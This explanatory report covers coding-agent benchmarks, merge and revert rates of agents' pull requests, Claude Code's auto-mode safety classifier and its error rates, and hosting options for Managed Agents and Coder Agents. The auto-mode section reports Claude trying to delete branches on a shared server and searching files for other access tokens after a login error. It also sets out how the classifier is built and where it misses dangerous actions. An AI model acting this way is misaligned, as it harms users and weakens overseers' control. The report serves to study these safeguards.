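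#### A benchmark of mergeable code

FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes a rival coding agent called Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's change, not only whether the code works. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the October version. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each.

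Like real requests, the prompts leave things out, so the agent has to work out from the existing code which conventions to follow and what to test. In one kind of task, the prompt points to a bug that also exists in a similar piece of code nearby. An agent that fixes only the bug it was shown has followed the instructions but left the other one in the software. The benchmark is relevant to routines because a routine may run at 2 a.m., when Claude has nobody to ask about what the prompt left out.

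A solution that fails any of a task's blocking criteria scores zero. Other solutions receive a weighted score for the criteria they meet. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, while Grok 4.7 came third in Cognition's table with 28.6%. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

If all tasks count equally, that score means at least 49.1% of the attempts passed every blocking criterion, because a solution can score at most 100%. If the passing solutions averaged 80%, for example, about 61% of attempts passed, so the score isn't the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Up to about half of the attempts by one of the best models had a fault serious enough to stop a merge.

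Larger tasks may explain part of the drop. The reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, on which Opus 5.5 scored 54.6%. But Cognition also made the criteria stricter, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of task size alone.

#### How often do maintainers merge agents' work?

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in real projects between February and April 2025. It compared them with 567 that the same developers had made without Claude Code in the same projects.

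| | With Claude Code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged without changes, as a share of those merged | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Merged without changes, as a share of all | 46% | 53% |

Of the Claude Code pull requests that developers revised before merging, 47.7% needed bug fixes and 29.0% needed documentation changes. Most rejections were for project-related reasons, such as someone having already found another solution or the change being too big to review.

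*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents. Maintainers merged 59.0% of the 459 from Claude Code and 82.6% of those from OpenAI's Codex. Part of the gap between 59.0% and the 83.8% that Watanabe and colleagues found for Claude Code comes from how the researchers chose their data. Watanabe and colleagues left out pull requests that were still open and any they couldn't match with another by the same person. In the larger collection, 6.9% of all the agents' pull requests were still open, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026).

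The ranking of the agents isn't stable either. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Claude had the highest acceptance rate of the agents compared, even though people mostly used it in larger and more complex repositories.

#### What a merge leaves out

A merge is weak evidence of a pull request's quality. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that, for both people's and agents' pull requests, the strongest predictors of a merge were attributes of the person or account submitting the work.

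Sometimes nobody seems to have read the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of a human review. In *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), the median time to merge a performance improvement was 0.03 hours (just under two minutes) when an agent wrote it and 2.65 hours when a person did. The developer may have read the agent's code before opening the pull request, but two minutes leaves little time for anyone else to read it.

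What happens after the merge is more informative. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests for 90 days:

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

The Claude Code sample is too small to show whether its work is more or less reliable than people's. Kraishan also identified reverts from the wording of later commits, so the count misses code that someone rewrote without saying so in the commit message.

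Code can also stay in a project and still need a lot of repair. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites a study in which developers removed agents' code about as often as people's, but made corrective changes to it at about 1.5 times the rate. A team that counts only reverts would miss this extra work.

These studies mostly cover code from 2025, and today's models are much stronger. People also chose the tasks and could watch the agent, so the figures don't show how often an unattended run succeeds.

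The research suggests keeping changes small. In Kraishan's study, Claude Code pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for those written by people. They also waited longest for a first human review, at a median of 12.6 hours. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which maintainers merged larger changes less often, regardless of which agent wrote them. Unmerged pull requests also tended to fail more automatic checks. In a routine's prompt, users can set a maximum size for changes and tell Claude to run the tests before it opens a pull request.

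### Does the agent stay within what the user asked?

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which Claude went too far, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes several. When a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Another time, Claude hit a login error partway through a task and started searching files for other access tokens. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, because the agent is trying to help but takes a step the user wouldn't have approved.

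#### How auto mode judges an action

Auto mode is Claude Code's main defence against this when nobody is watching. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it handles most actions in this order:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule requires a person's approval, and a narrow allow rule lets the action run. Claude Code ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands.
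2. It allows actions that only read information and most edits to files in the working folder.
3. A separate model, the classifier, judges almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

The classifier receives the user's messages, most of Claude's tool calls and the project's `CLAUDE.md` file, which contains standing instructions. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, which could contain a prompt injection.

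In the March design, the classifier worked in two stages. A fast filter gave only a yes or no and erred towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the model reviewed it again, this time reasoning before deciding. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions that the classifier let through from 6.6% to 17%.

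The hardest part is deciding what the user has agreed to. "Clean up the PR" doesn't authorise a force push, for example. To lift a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch.

Users can also set limits in the conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier rereads these limits each time it checks an action, so a limit can stop applying during a long run if compaction removes it. A deny rule is safer because Claude Code stores it outside the conversation.

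#### After repeated blocks

After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks a person. If the person approves the waiting action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change these limits.

Scripts that run Claude Code with `claude -p` often have no way to ask anyone for approval. In March, Anthropic ended such a run when it reached the limit on blocked actions. Now Claude skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of the work. A script can therefore finish with part of the job missing, so its owner needs to check the output.

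#### The `auto` policy in Managed Agents

The `auto` permission policy in Managed Agents does a similar job but differs in some important ways:

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | `auto` in Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | By default in most new interactive sessions and routine runs | Only if the developer selects it |
| A high-risk action | Claude Code blocks it, but the user can often approve it | The server denies it, and the application can't override this |
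| No clear decision | Claude Code blocks the action | The session waits for approval |
| Source of the user's intentions | The user's messages and `CLAUDE.md` | `user.message` events |

The third row matters most at night, when nobody may be there to respond. If the check in Claude Code fails to produce a decision, Claude can't take that action but may be able to finish the task another way. In the same situation, a Managed Agents session stops until someone answers. Anthropic records a reason code, either `high_risk` or `indeterminate`, with each automatic decision to deny a call or ask for approval, so developers can find out afterwards why the session stopped.

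#### How often is the classifier wrong?

Anthropic published its first error rates in March, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) added more in August. The last row of the table comes from an independent test, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises.

| What the classifier judged | Dangerous actions it allowed | Harmless actions it blocked |
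|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions from employees' sessions | 17% | |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
| Dangerous commands from an experiment with 1,053 testers | 11% | |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 7%, down from 12% before changes | |
| 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |

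A rate of 0.4% is about one wrong block in 250 tool calls, and most runs can continue after one because Claude tries something else. The 17% miss rate is more worrying because it comes from real mistakes of the kind a routine is likely to make. With only 52 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

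The results of the independent test depended heavily on how the request was worded. The test used 128 scenarios based on four common jobs, such as restarting a service or cleaning up branches, and placed targets that Claude was allowed to touch next to ones it wasn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the work, and Claude Opus labelled the actions, with some human checking. Auto mode allows many actions without consulting the classifier, so only 160 of the 253 actions reached it. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions among those 160.

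BestHub points out that the 81% is consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because the test was built from borderline cases. But a vague saved prompt can create borderline cases too. "Remove old test servers" leaves Claude to decide which servers are old and which are for testing. A list of names, or a rule such as "only servers whose names start with `tmp-`", leaves the classifier much less to judge.

All these figures are for Claude Code, so they may not apply to the `auto` policy in Managed Agents.

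### Does step-by-step approval protect anyone?

Auto mode removes a safeguard by having a classifier review commands instead of a person. A person who knows the project may notice that a "test" database contains real customers' records, but the classifier can't tell that from the command. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully read every request.

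Anthropic says that few people supervise Claude's work. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to its August article. This figure alone proves little, since most of the requests are probably safe to approve.

A better test is what people do when a request is dangerous. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers used Claude Code in a practice environment. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced a normal permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command:

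| | Commands blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode, shown the same commands | 937 | 89% |

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The testers also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Engineers working on a live system might be more careful than the testers, who had no project of their own to protect. But the engineers would have to be much more careful to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

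Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was as serious as damaging a live system, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work. A model also graded the harm.

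In practice, manual approval was often limited or turned off. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to let some shell commands run without approval.

People do seem to consider larger decisions carefully. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates don't measure the same thing, since a user may reject a plan in order to improve it. Still, they suggest that reviewing what Claude intends to do is more useful than reviewing each command. Asking less often won't be enough by itself, because even the testers who had seen few prompts approved most of the dangerous commands.

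No careful reviewer is available when a routine runs at 2 a.m., so the run can use the classifier, wait until morning, or have so little access that a mistake does limited damage. The evidence supports using the classifier for ordinary steps and a person for the few irreversible ones, such as changing a live database. An ask rule in Claude Code, or `always_ask` in Managed Agents, makes the run wait for that person. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

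### Who has to review the result?

Auto mode doesn't judge whether code is correct. If Claude misunderstands a bug and edits the wrong function, the edit normally goes through without reaching the classifier, because the file is in the working folder. Someone still has to read the diff and test the change.

A routine's work should be checked by its owner or a colleague who knows the code, since the work appears under the owner's name. The developer of an application built on Managed Agents has to decide whether its own staff or its customers will check the work, and tell them so. An AI reviewer can find some of the bugs before a person checks the work, but it misses many.

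Auto mode supports this division of work. By default, the classifier blocks Claude from approving its own pull request, turning off a project's automatic checks, or deleting a test that protects a security feature. These blocks can fail, so the team still needs GitHub's branch rules.

More automation also means more to review. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, though this isn't a controlled comparison. With an increase that size, reviewers who are already busy would have to spend less time on each change or let changes wait. It makes sense to add routines only as fast as people can review the resulting work.

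### Is the service available when a run is due?

A run also depends on several services that the user doesn't control, including the model. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government learned of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) for Claude Fable 5 and forced Anthropic to withdraw the model three days after its release. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, but in the meantime anyone who had built an agent around Fable 5 would have needed another model. A team can prepare for this by testing its agent on a second model.

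The safety check can be unavailable too. When Anthropic's server is reviewing a session's actions and returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out, Claude Code denies the action. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it can stop Claude's turn. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its servers, and a new routine run may then have to wait for a person's approval. A fault in the checker can therefore stop a run even when Claude is working normally, because the design puts safety before finishing the job.

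Some runs never start because a GitHub connection has expired or an hourly cap has been reached. A program that starts routines through the API can also stop working if nobody updates it. Anthropic may change the API while routines are in preview, and it promises to keep only the newest version and the two before it working.

When a run doesn't happen, no error appears where people expect the result. Someone will probably notice a missing nightly report the next morning, but an urgent job needs a backup that doesn't depend on Claude. The online shop's monitoring tool, for example, should alert the on-call engineer when the checkout fails, whether or not the routine has started.

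## Who can host the agents, and how does Coder's alternative compare?

Anthropic can host all of Managed Agents, or the customer can host either the sandboxes or the whole service. In each case, the text that Claude reads goes to a company that runs the model. Coder, which sells software for running development environments on a customer's own infrastructure, has a competing agent that also works with models other than Claude, including ones the customer hosts.

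### What does a company give up when Anthropic hosts everything?

A hosted session can resume after a pause because Anthropic stores its conversation history, sandbox state and output files. Anthropic keeps this data until the customer deletes it, and the customer has to delete uploaded files separately. In the build repair, the stored data includes the text of `report.py`, the build output and Claude's summary.

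According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company doesn't train models on retained data without the customer's express permission. But some customers have promised their clients or a regulator that no supplier will keep their data, and others handle medical records. Anthropic's special arrangements for these two groups don't cover the hosted service.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the response. The exceptions are data the law requires it to keep and content its automated safety systems flag, which it may keep for up to two years.

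Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, a supplier and a hospital must sign a business associate agreement before the supplier can handle patients' records. Anthropic's HIPAA arrangement allows some storage but requires encryption, access controls and audit logs.

Anthropic now calls its original arrangement "Legacy ZDR" because it has added another, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), for its most capable models. With EFS ZDR, the data needed for safety checks goes to the customer's own storage. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage and transfers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

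The three arrangements have different effects on hosted Managed Agents:

| Arrangement | If the organisation tries to start a hosted session |
|---|---|
| Legacy ZDR | The session may run, but Anthropic stores it |
| EFS ZDR | Anthropic doesn't run the session |
| HIPAA readiness | The API rejects the request |

A developer at a company with Legacy ZDR could therefore try Managed Agents, see no error and wrongly assume that Anthropic isn't storing anything.

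### Self-hosted sandboxes

In May 2026, Anthropic began to let customers run the sandbox while it continued to run the harness. The feature is still in beta. Anthropic connects the two through a queue, so the build repair would go as follows:

1. The team creates an environment of the type `self_hosted` and starts a worker, a program that carries out Claude's tool calls, on its own server.
2. The application creates a session. Anthropic adds the session to the environment's queue, where it waits until a worker claims it.
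3. The worker claims the session and downloads the agent's skills and memory stores.
4. Claude, on Anthropic's side, asks to run `make build`. The worker runs the command and returns the error message.
5. Claude asks for the relevant files, requests the edit and runs the build again in the same way.

The worker only makes outbound connections, so the company doesn't have to open its firewall to incoming traffic. If no worker is available, the session waits in the queue instead of failing.

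When Claude reads a file such as `report.py`, the worker sends the text to Anthropic as a tool result, and Anthropic stores it in the session log. An agent that reads most of a small repository therefore sends most of it to Anthropic. Anthropic's launch announcement promised that files and repositories would not leave the customer's perimeter, but this is true only of the repository as a whole.

| | Where it goes |
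|---|---|
| Code and files | They stay with the customer, except for what the agent reads or prints |
| Vault credentials | Anthropic |
| Session log, skills and memory stores | Anthropic |
| Model requests | Anthropic |

Self-hosted sandboxes therefore don't qualify for zero data retention or HIPAA coverage. They are more useful to a company that needs control over the machine. The customer can install its own monitoring software and, for large builds, provide more than the 8 GB of memory in Anthropic's own sandboxes.

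The team also has to put the repository on the machine, because Anthropic's API rejects sessions that attach a file or GitHub repository to a self-hosted environment. Sessions there can attach only memory stores.

A company can run "self-hosted" sandboxes on its own machines or rent ones that work with the service from Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal, Vercel and other providers. Cloudflare's *Run Claude Managed Agents in a sandbox* describes a template that gives each session its own sandbox, restricts its outbound traffic and saves its state while the session sleeps. The code then runs in the company's Cloudflare account, so the company has to trust Cloudflare as well as Anthropic.

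#### New security duties

A worker needs a key to collect work and return results. Anyone who steals this key could do the same, and Anthropic may not notice the theft. The customer has to cancel a stolen key, and the cancellation takes effect on the worker's next request. The main Claude API key should never be on the same machine, because the agent's commands could read it.

If a worker stops unexpectedly, it can leave a copy of the agent's memories on the server. Making a memory store read-only protects only the original. An agent with `bash` can still change the local copy, and later tool calls in that session may read the altered version. A team that can't accept this has to turn off `bash` and any custom tool that can write to the sandbox's files.

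### MCP tunnels

Even with a self-hosted sandbox, Anthropic's servers normally can't reach an MCP server behind a company's firewall. If the build team keeps its bug list on such a server, the team could put the server on the public internet, but then anyone could try to attack it.

MCP tunnels, which Anthropic announced alongside self-hosted sandboxes, avoid this. The company installs a small gateway inside its network, and the gateway makes a single encrypted outbound connection to Anthropic. When Claude looks up a bug, the request travels through this connection to the private server, and the answer returns the same way.

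Tunnels and self-hosted sandboxes can be used separately. For example, a tunnel lets an agent in Anthropic's own sandbox use a private database, and a self-hosted sandbox can run code without a tunnel. A company that hosts the sandbox can also do without a tunnel by having its worker offer the MCP server's functions as custom tools.

Both methods send the answers to Anthropic, because Claude has to read them. For example, if the agent asks for a customer's order history, that history becomes part of the session log. Tunnels, which are still a research preview, don't qualify for ZDR or HIPAA coverage either.

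### Self-hosted Managed Agents

On November 12, Anthropic opened a private beta in which the customer runs the whole service except Claude itself. Previously, a company that wanted this had to build its own platform. Customers request access through their Anthropic account team.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz*, lists the parts that a customer installs:

- `cma-server`, which runs the harness and the API
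- a PostgreSQL database, version 16 or later, which stores the agents, sessions and history
- workers, which run the agent's shell and file tools

Anthropic supplies files that set these up with Docker or Kubernetes, two common systems for running containers. Employees can sign in with their usual company accounts. Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs.

In the build repair, the company's server would receive the task, send Claude the history and pass the tool calls to a worker. The data would go to these places:

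| | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Code and files | They stay with the customer, except for what goes into model requests |
| Credentials | The customer's server or its own secrets manager |
| Session log | The customer's database |
| Model requests | Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform, Microsoft Foundry, or the customer's own gateway |

A company can use a gateway, a server between the agents and the model provider, to check or record requests. Credentials still stay outside the sandbox, as in the hosted service. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, points out that this protection covers MCP tools and "supported API calls", so a team should check any other service its agent uses.

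#### What still leaves the network

Vonk (2026), in *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, compares Anthropic's promise of agents "inside your security perimeter" with its documentation. Every model request sends the conversation so far outside that perimeter, including file contents, command output and web pages. A list of allowed hosts limits where the agent can connect, but not what it sends to the model.

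If the company uses Anthropic's own API, each request also includes identifiers for the session, agent and environment. These contain no names or content, but they show when the server created them, and the customer can't turn them off. The server doesn't send them if the company uses one of the other providers.

Vonk also found that when a safety classifier declines a request to Anthropic's API, the server by default lets another Claude model answer, possibly a weaker one. Nothing alerts the customer, but the session history shows the change. A team that has tested its agent on one model may prefer an error, which it can get by setting `inference.model_fallback` to `false`.

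#### Missing features and extra work

The self-hosted version has the same core API, so developers can reuse much of their code. But they can't transfer existing agents or sessions and have to create them again on the new server. According to Cornelißen, it also lacks several features of the hosted service:

- scheduled deployments
- webhooks
- the Files API, which stores uploaded files
- the ready-made skills for Word, PDF, PowerPoint and Excel

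Delegation to other agents is also limited. A company needs its own scheduler if it wants the build agent to run every night, and it needs another way to get alerts if it relies on webhooks to learn that approvals are waiting.

The customer also has to install updates, secure the database and watch for unusual activity. The server never deletes sessions based on age, so a company that wants to keep transcripts for only 90 days has to delete the older ones itself. Groups that shouldn't see each other's data need separate installations.

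In *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*, Owen (2026) cites a report by the technology site The New Stack that customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. A warning at 11 p.m. on Friday would need a response by 7 a.m. on Saturday. Owen considers the self-hosted version suitable only for teams that can respond at any hour.

Anthropic hadn't published a price for the server software when Cornelißen wrote on November 13. Customers pay their chosen provider for the model as usual.

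#### Does self-hosting bring zero data retention?

It can, but not with every model. The company stores the transcripts itself, and if it has Legacy ZDR, that covers its requests to Anthropic's API. If it uses Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud provider's data terms apply instead.

The exceptions are Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts and outputs for these models must be kept for 30 days on every platform. Anthropic says this is because some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slightly different prompts that try to get past the model's safeguards. Staff can't read the data by default, and a log records each time a reviewer opens it.

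A company with Legacy ZDR that wants to host its own agents therefore has three main options:

- It can use a model without this rule, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and keep zero retention.
- It can turn on 30-day retention for one workspace and use Fable 5.2 there, while its other workspaces keep zero retention.
- It can use Fable 5.2 through Amazon or Google, where the retained data stays in that provider's cloud.

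Anthropic designed EFS ZDR for these models but lists self-hosted Managed Agents as eligible only under Legacy ZDR, so EFS ZDR doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic makes no HIPAA exception for self-hosting either, so a hospital can't get coverage for patient records just by moving the service to its own servers.

#### Can it run a model other than Claude?

Anthropic doesn't document any way to do this. Cornelißen's introduction says that customers choose the model themselves, but they actually choose between providers of Claude. Anthropic's announcement likewise describes choosing where "requests to Claude" go.

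A company could in theory program its gateway to pass these requests to another model and translate the replies. Anthropic doesn't support this, and a harness designed for Claude might work badly with a different model. Self-hosted Managed Agents therefore lets a company control its infrastructure but not choose its model developer.

### Coder Agents

Coder offers both. Coder (2026) announced the beta of Coder Agents on May 6, about two weeks before Anthropic made its self-hosted sandboxes publicly available. Coder Agents uses its own agent rather than a version of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

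The agent loop runs in Coder's control plane, the central software that manages users, settings and workspaces. A workspace is a development environment on the company's infrastructure. The build repair might go as follows:

1. A developer describes the failed build in Coder's chat window, or the build system sends the task through Coder's API.
2. The control plane sends the task to one of the models that the company's administrators have approved.
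3. The model asks to run the build, and Coder starts a workspace.
4. The workspace runs the build, and the control plane passes the error message to the model.
5. The model corrects the code, runs the build again and opens a pull request.

This resembles Anthropic's separation of harness and sandbox. Coder starts a workspace only when the agent has to run code.

InfoQ's *Coder Agents Enable Running AI Coding Workflows on Self-Hosted Infrastructure* adds that GitHub Actions, Slack and other systems can start tasks through the API. Developers can also keep using Claude Code, Codex or Cursor inside Coder's workspaces, so a company can move to Coder's own agent gradually.

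#### Where the data goes

With Coder's product, a company keeps its code and the whole agent system on infrastructure it controls. Its credentials and conversation history should be there too, but Coder's announcement doesn't explain how the product stores them or whether code in a workspace can read the credentials. A buyer should ask, because self-hosting alone doesn't protect credentials from prompt injection.

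Coder sends model requests directly to the provider the customer chooses, without routing them through its own service. It supports Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Bedrock, as well as models on the customer's own servers.

Coder advertises that source code and prompts never have to leave the customer's network, which is true only if the customer also hosts the model. If the customer uses Claude through Anthropic's API, the text of `report.py` goes to Anthropic, as it does with self-hosted Managed Agents.

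Coder Agents can run in an air-gapped network, one with no internet connection, if the model is self-hosted. A defence contractor with such a network couldn't use any version of Managed Agents, because Claude runs outside that network. To use Coder Agents there, the contractor would need enough hardware to run a capable model and would be limited to models it can download.

#### Price and survey figures

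Coder offered the beta with all features and no usage limits through September. Its announcement doesn't give a price for later months or a date for a finished version, so a company considering the product in December has to ask Coder about both. The company also can't learn much about its future costs from a free trial, because it will have to pay for the workspaces and the model as well as any licence.

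The same announcement reports that 61% of engineering teams already run agents, and that 70% of companies run them on infrastructure "never designed to support them". These figures make the infrastructure that Coder sells seem necessary, and Coder doesn't say how many people were surveyed or how the questions were worded. The 70% figure also doesn't show that the existing infrastructure works badly, since companies use many ordinary servers for tasks they didn't have in mind when they bought them.

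### The four options compared

| | Hosted Managed Agents | Self-hosted sandboxes | Self-hosted Managed Agents | Coder Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the harness | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer | Customer |
| Where code runs | Anthropic's servers | Customer's servers or a sandbox provider | Customer's servers or cloud | Customer's servers or cloud |
| Who holds the credentials | Anthropic | Anthropic for vaults, customer for any others | Customer | Presumably the customer |
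| Who keeps the session log | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer | Presumably the customer |
| Where model requests go | Anthropic | Anthropic | A provider of Claude | A provider of the customer's choice, or its own model |
| Choice of model | Claude | Claude | Claude | Several developers' models |
| Anthropic's ZDR | No | No | Legacy ZDR, for eligible models | Depends on the provider and model |
| Anthropic's HIPAA coverage | No | No | No | Depends on the provider and model |
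| Works without any outside connection | No | No | No | Yes, with a self-hosted model |
| Status | Beta | Beta | Private beta | Beta from May |

A company that only wants to keep transcripts out of Anthropic's storage doesn't need a choice of models, so self-hosted Managed Agents may be enough, especially if it already buys Claude through Amazon or Google. Self-hosting is much less useful to a company that worries about depending on Anthropic, because hosting the harness doesn't help it replace Claude later.

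### Does a harness tuned to one model work better?

Anthropic argues for its own harness on the grounds that it knows Claude best, and its main example is the context resets that held back Claude Opus 4.5. The developer of a harness that serves models from several companies has more combinations to test and may learn about a new model's behavior later than Anthropic does.

But the resets show only that an outdated harness can hold a model back. They don't show that Anthropic's current harness is better than a well-maintained one from another company. In the code review study by Yang and colleagues, Claude also did well when running in GitHub's agent, although the study didn't test whether Claude would have done better in Anthropic's harness.

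The speed claims don't settle the question either. Anthropic claimed a tenfold speedup at launch but gave no measurement to support it. Customers who used self-hosted sandboxes reported building a first useful version in two days and a working one in under a week. These are selected accounts on the vendor's website, and they describe how quickly teams built their agents, not how well the agents worked. Another ready-made harness might have saved just as much time. Coder's announcement includes no results on actual tasks.

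A company can test the argument by giving both products the same Claude model and the same set of its own past bugs. It should count the fixes its engineers would merge, and measure the cost and review time. A small test won't detect a small advantage, though. If one product fixes 35 of 50 bugs and the other fixes 30, the difference could easily be chance.

A customer who hosts the harness can also weaken Anthropic's advantage by putting off updates and running a new Claude model in an old harness.

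#### The work that hosting saves

A simpler argument, that running agents takes a lot of work, is better supported. The media company Every had been running dozens of separate agents on rented servers, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026). Its engineers had to monitor them, repair crashes by hand and sign in again whenever access tokens expired. Every moved to a single shared agent on Managed Agents so that its small team could work on the agent itself.

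This is one company's experience, and the company changed its agent's design and its hosting at the same time. The experience gives a small team a reason to let someone else run the servers, but it doesn't show that Claude needs Anthropic's harness.

### Is independence from one model developer worth the extra work?

According to InfoQ, Coder's main argument is that its alternative avoids vendor lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a supplier once a company's work depends on it. If one model developer raises its prices or falls behind, the company can switch models and keep its workspaces, permissions and API connections.

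When Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a Managed Agents customer could have switched to another Claude model, such as Opus. Independence from Anthropic matters more if something affects every Claude model, such as a long outage or a legal ban. Buying Claude through Amazon or Google may help during an outage of Anthropic's API, but not if Claude is banned.

Switching models also takes more than changing a setting, because the new model may interpret prompts and use tools differently or need more attempts. A team that has tested only Claude would have to repeat its tests before it could trust another model with unattended work. To switch quickly, it would have to test a second model regularly and pay for those tests even if it never switches.

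Being able to switch models is also only useful if there are good alternatives. On FrontierCode 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to Claude Opus 5.5, but the third model in Cognition's table was far behind both. A company could probably switch between the top two without losing much on similar coding tasks, but access to many more models would add less.

A company can also become dependent on Coder. If it builds its permissions, workspaces and automated tasks around Coder's software, it can change models easily but would have to rebuild much of that setup to leave Coder.

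Whether cheaper models can pay for the extra work depends on how much the company uses them. Suppose that looking after a self-hosted platform takes a quarter of an engineer's time, at a cost of $50,000 a year. These are invented figures, and they leave out the platform's licence and servers:

| Yearly spending on model tokens | Saving on tokens needed to cover the upkeep |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | Impossible, even if the tokens were free |
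| $100,000 | 50% |
| $1,000,000 | 5% |

A small team would therefore need another reason to choose Coder over hosted Managed Agents, such as a rule against storing transcripts with a supplier. A company that has to host its own agents anyway would have similar upkeep with either product, so the extra cost of independence would mainly be testing other models, plus any difference in licence fees. Neither company's announcement gives those fees.

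## What do hosted agents do for Anthropic's business?

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses that pay for what they use, so an agent that works for hours can bring in much more than a person who asks a few questions. The company's revenue has grown very quickly since April, but neither the main news reports on its share offering nor outside analysts give a figure for how much of that growth came from Managed Agents.

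### Revenue at the time of the launch

Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $30 billion in April 2026, the month it launched all three products, according to the news site Parameter. It had been $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $1 billion a year before that, according to the investment company InterCapital.

Annualised revenue, also called the run rate, projects the revenue from a short recent period over a whole year. If the period is a month, a run rate of $30 billion means that Anthropic earned $2.5 billion in that month. The research company Sacra's profile, *Anthropic*, draws on the share-offering documents and gives revenue of $4.7 billion for the first three months of 2026 and $4.6 billion for the whole of 2025.

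The run rate is a reasonable guide to the current size of a company growing this fast. But it assumes customers will keep spending at the same rate, and many of Anthropic's customers have not promised to.

Most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses. InterCapital puts their share at about 85%, while PitchBook (2026) and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put it at about 80%. At a run rate of $30 billion, that would be $24 billion to $25.5 billion a year.

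### The latest figures

On October 26, Anthropic published the documents for an initial public offering (IPO), and on November 2 it added third-quarter results. The company planned for its shares to start trading on November 19 at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*).

These documents give actual revenue, which makes it possible to check the earlier run rates:

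| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Revenue multiplied by four | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | | $18.9 billion | About −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | $46.2 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | $67.8 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The reported run rates fit these results. For example, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) gives $47 billion for late May, close to four times second-quarter revenue. Sacra estimates that the run rate reached $80 billion by the end of October, but that figure did not come from Anthropic.

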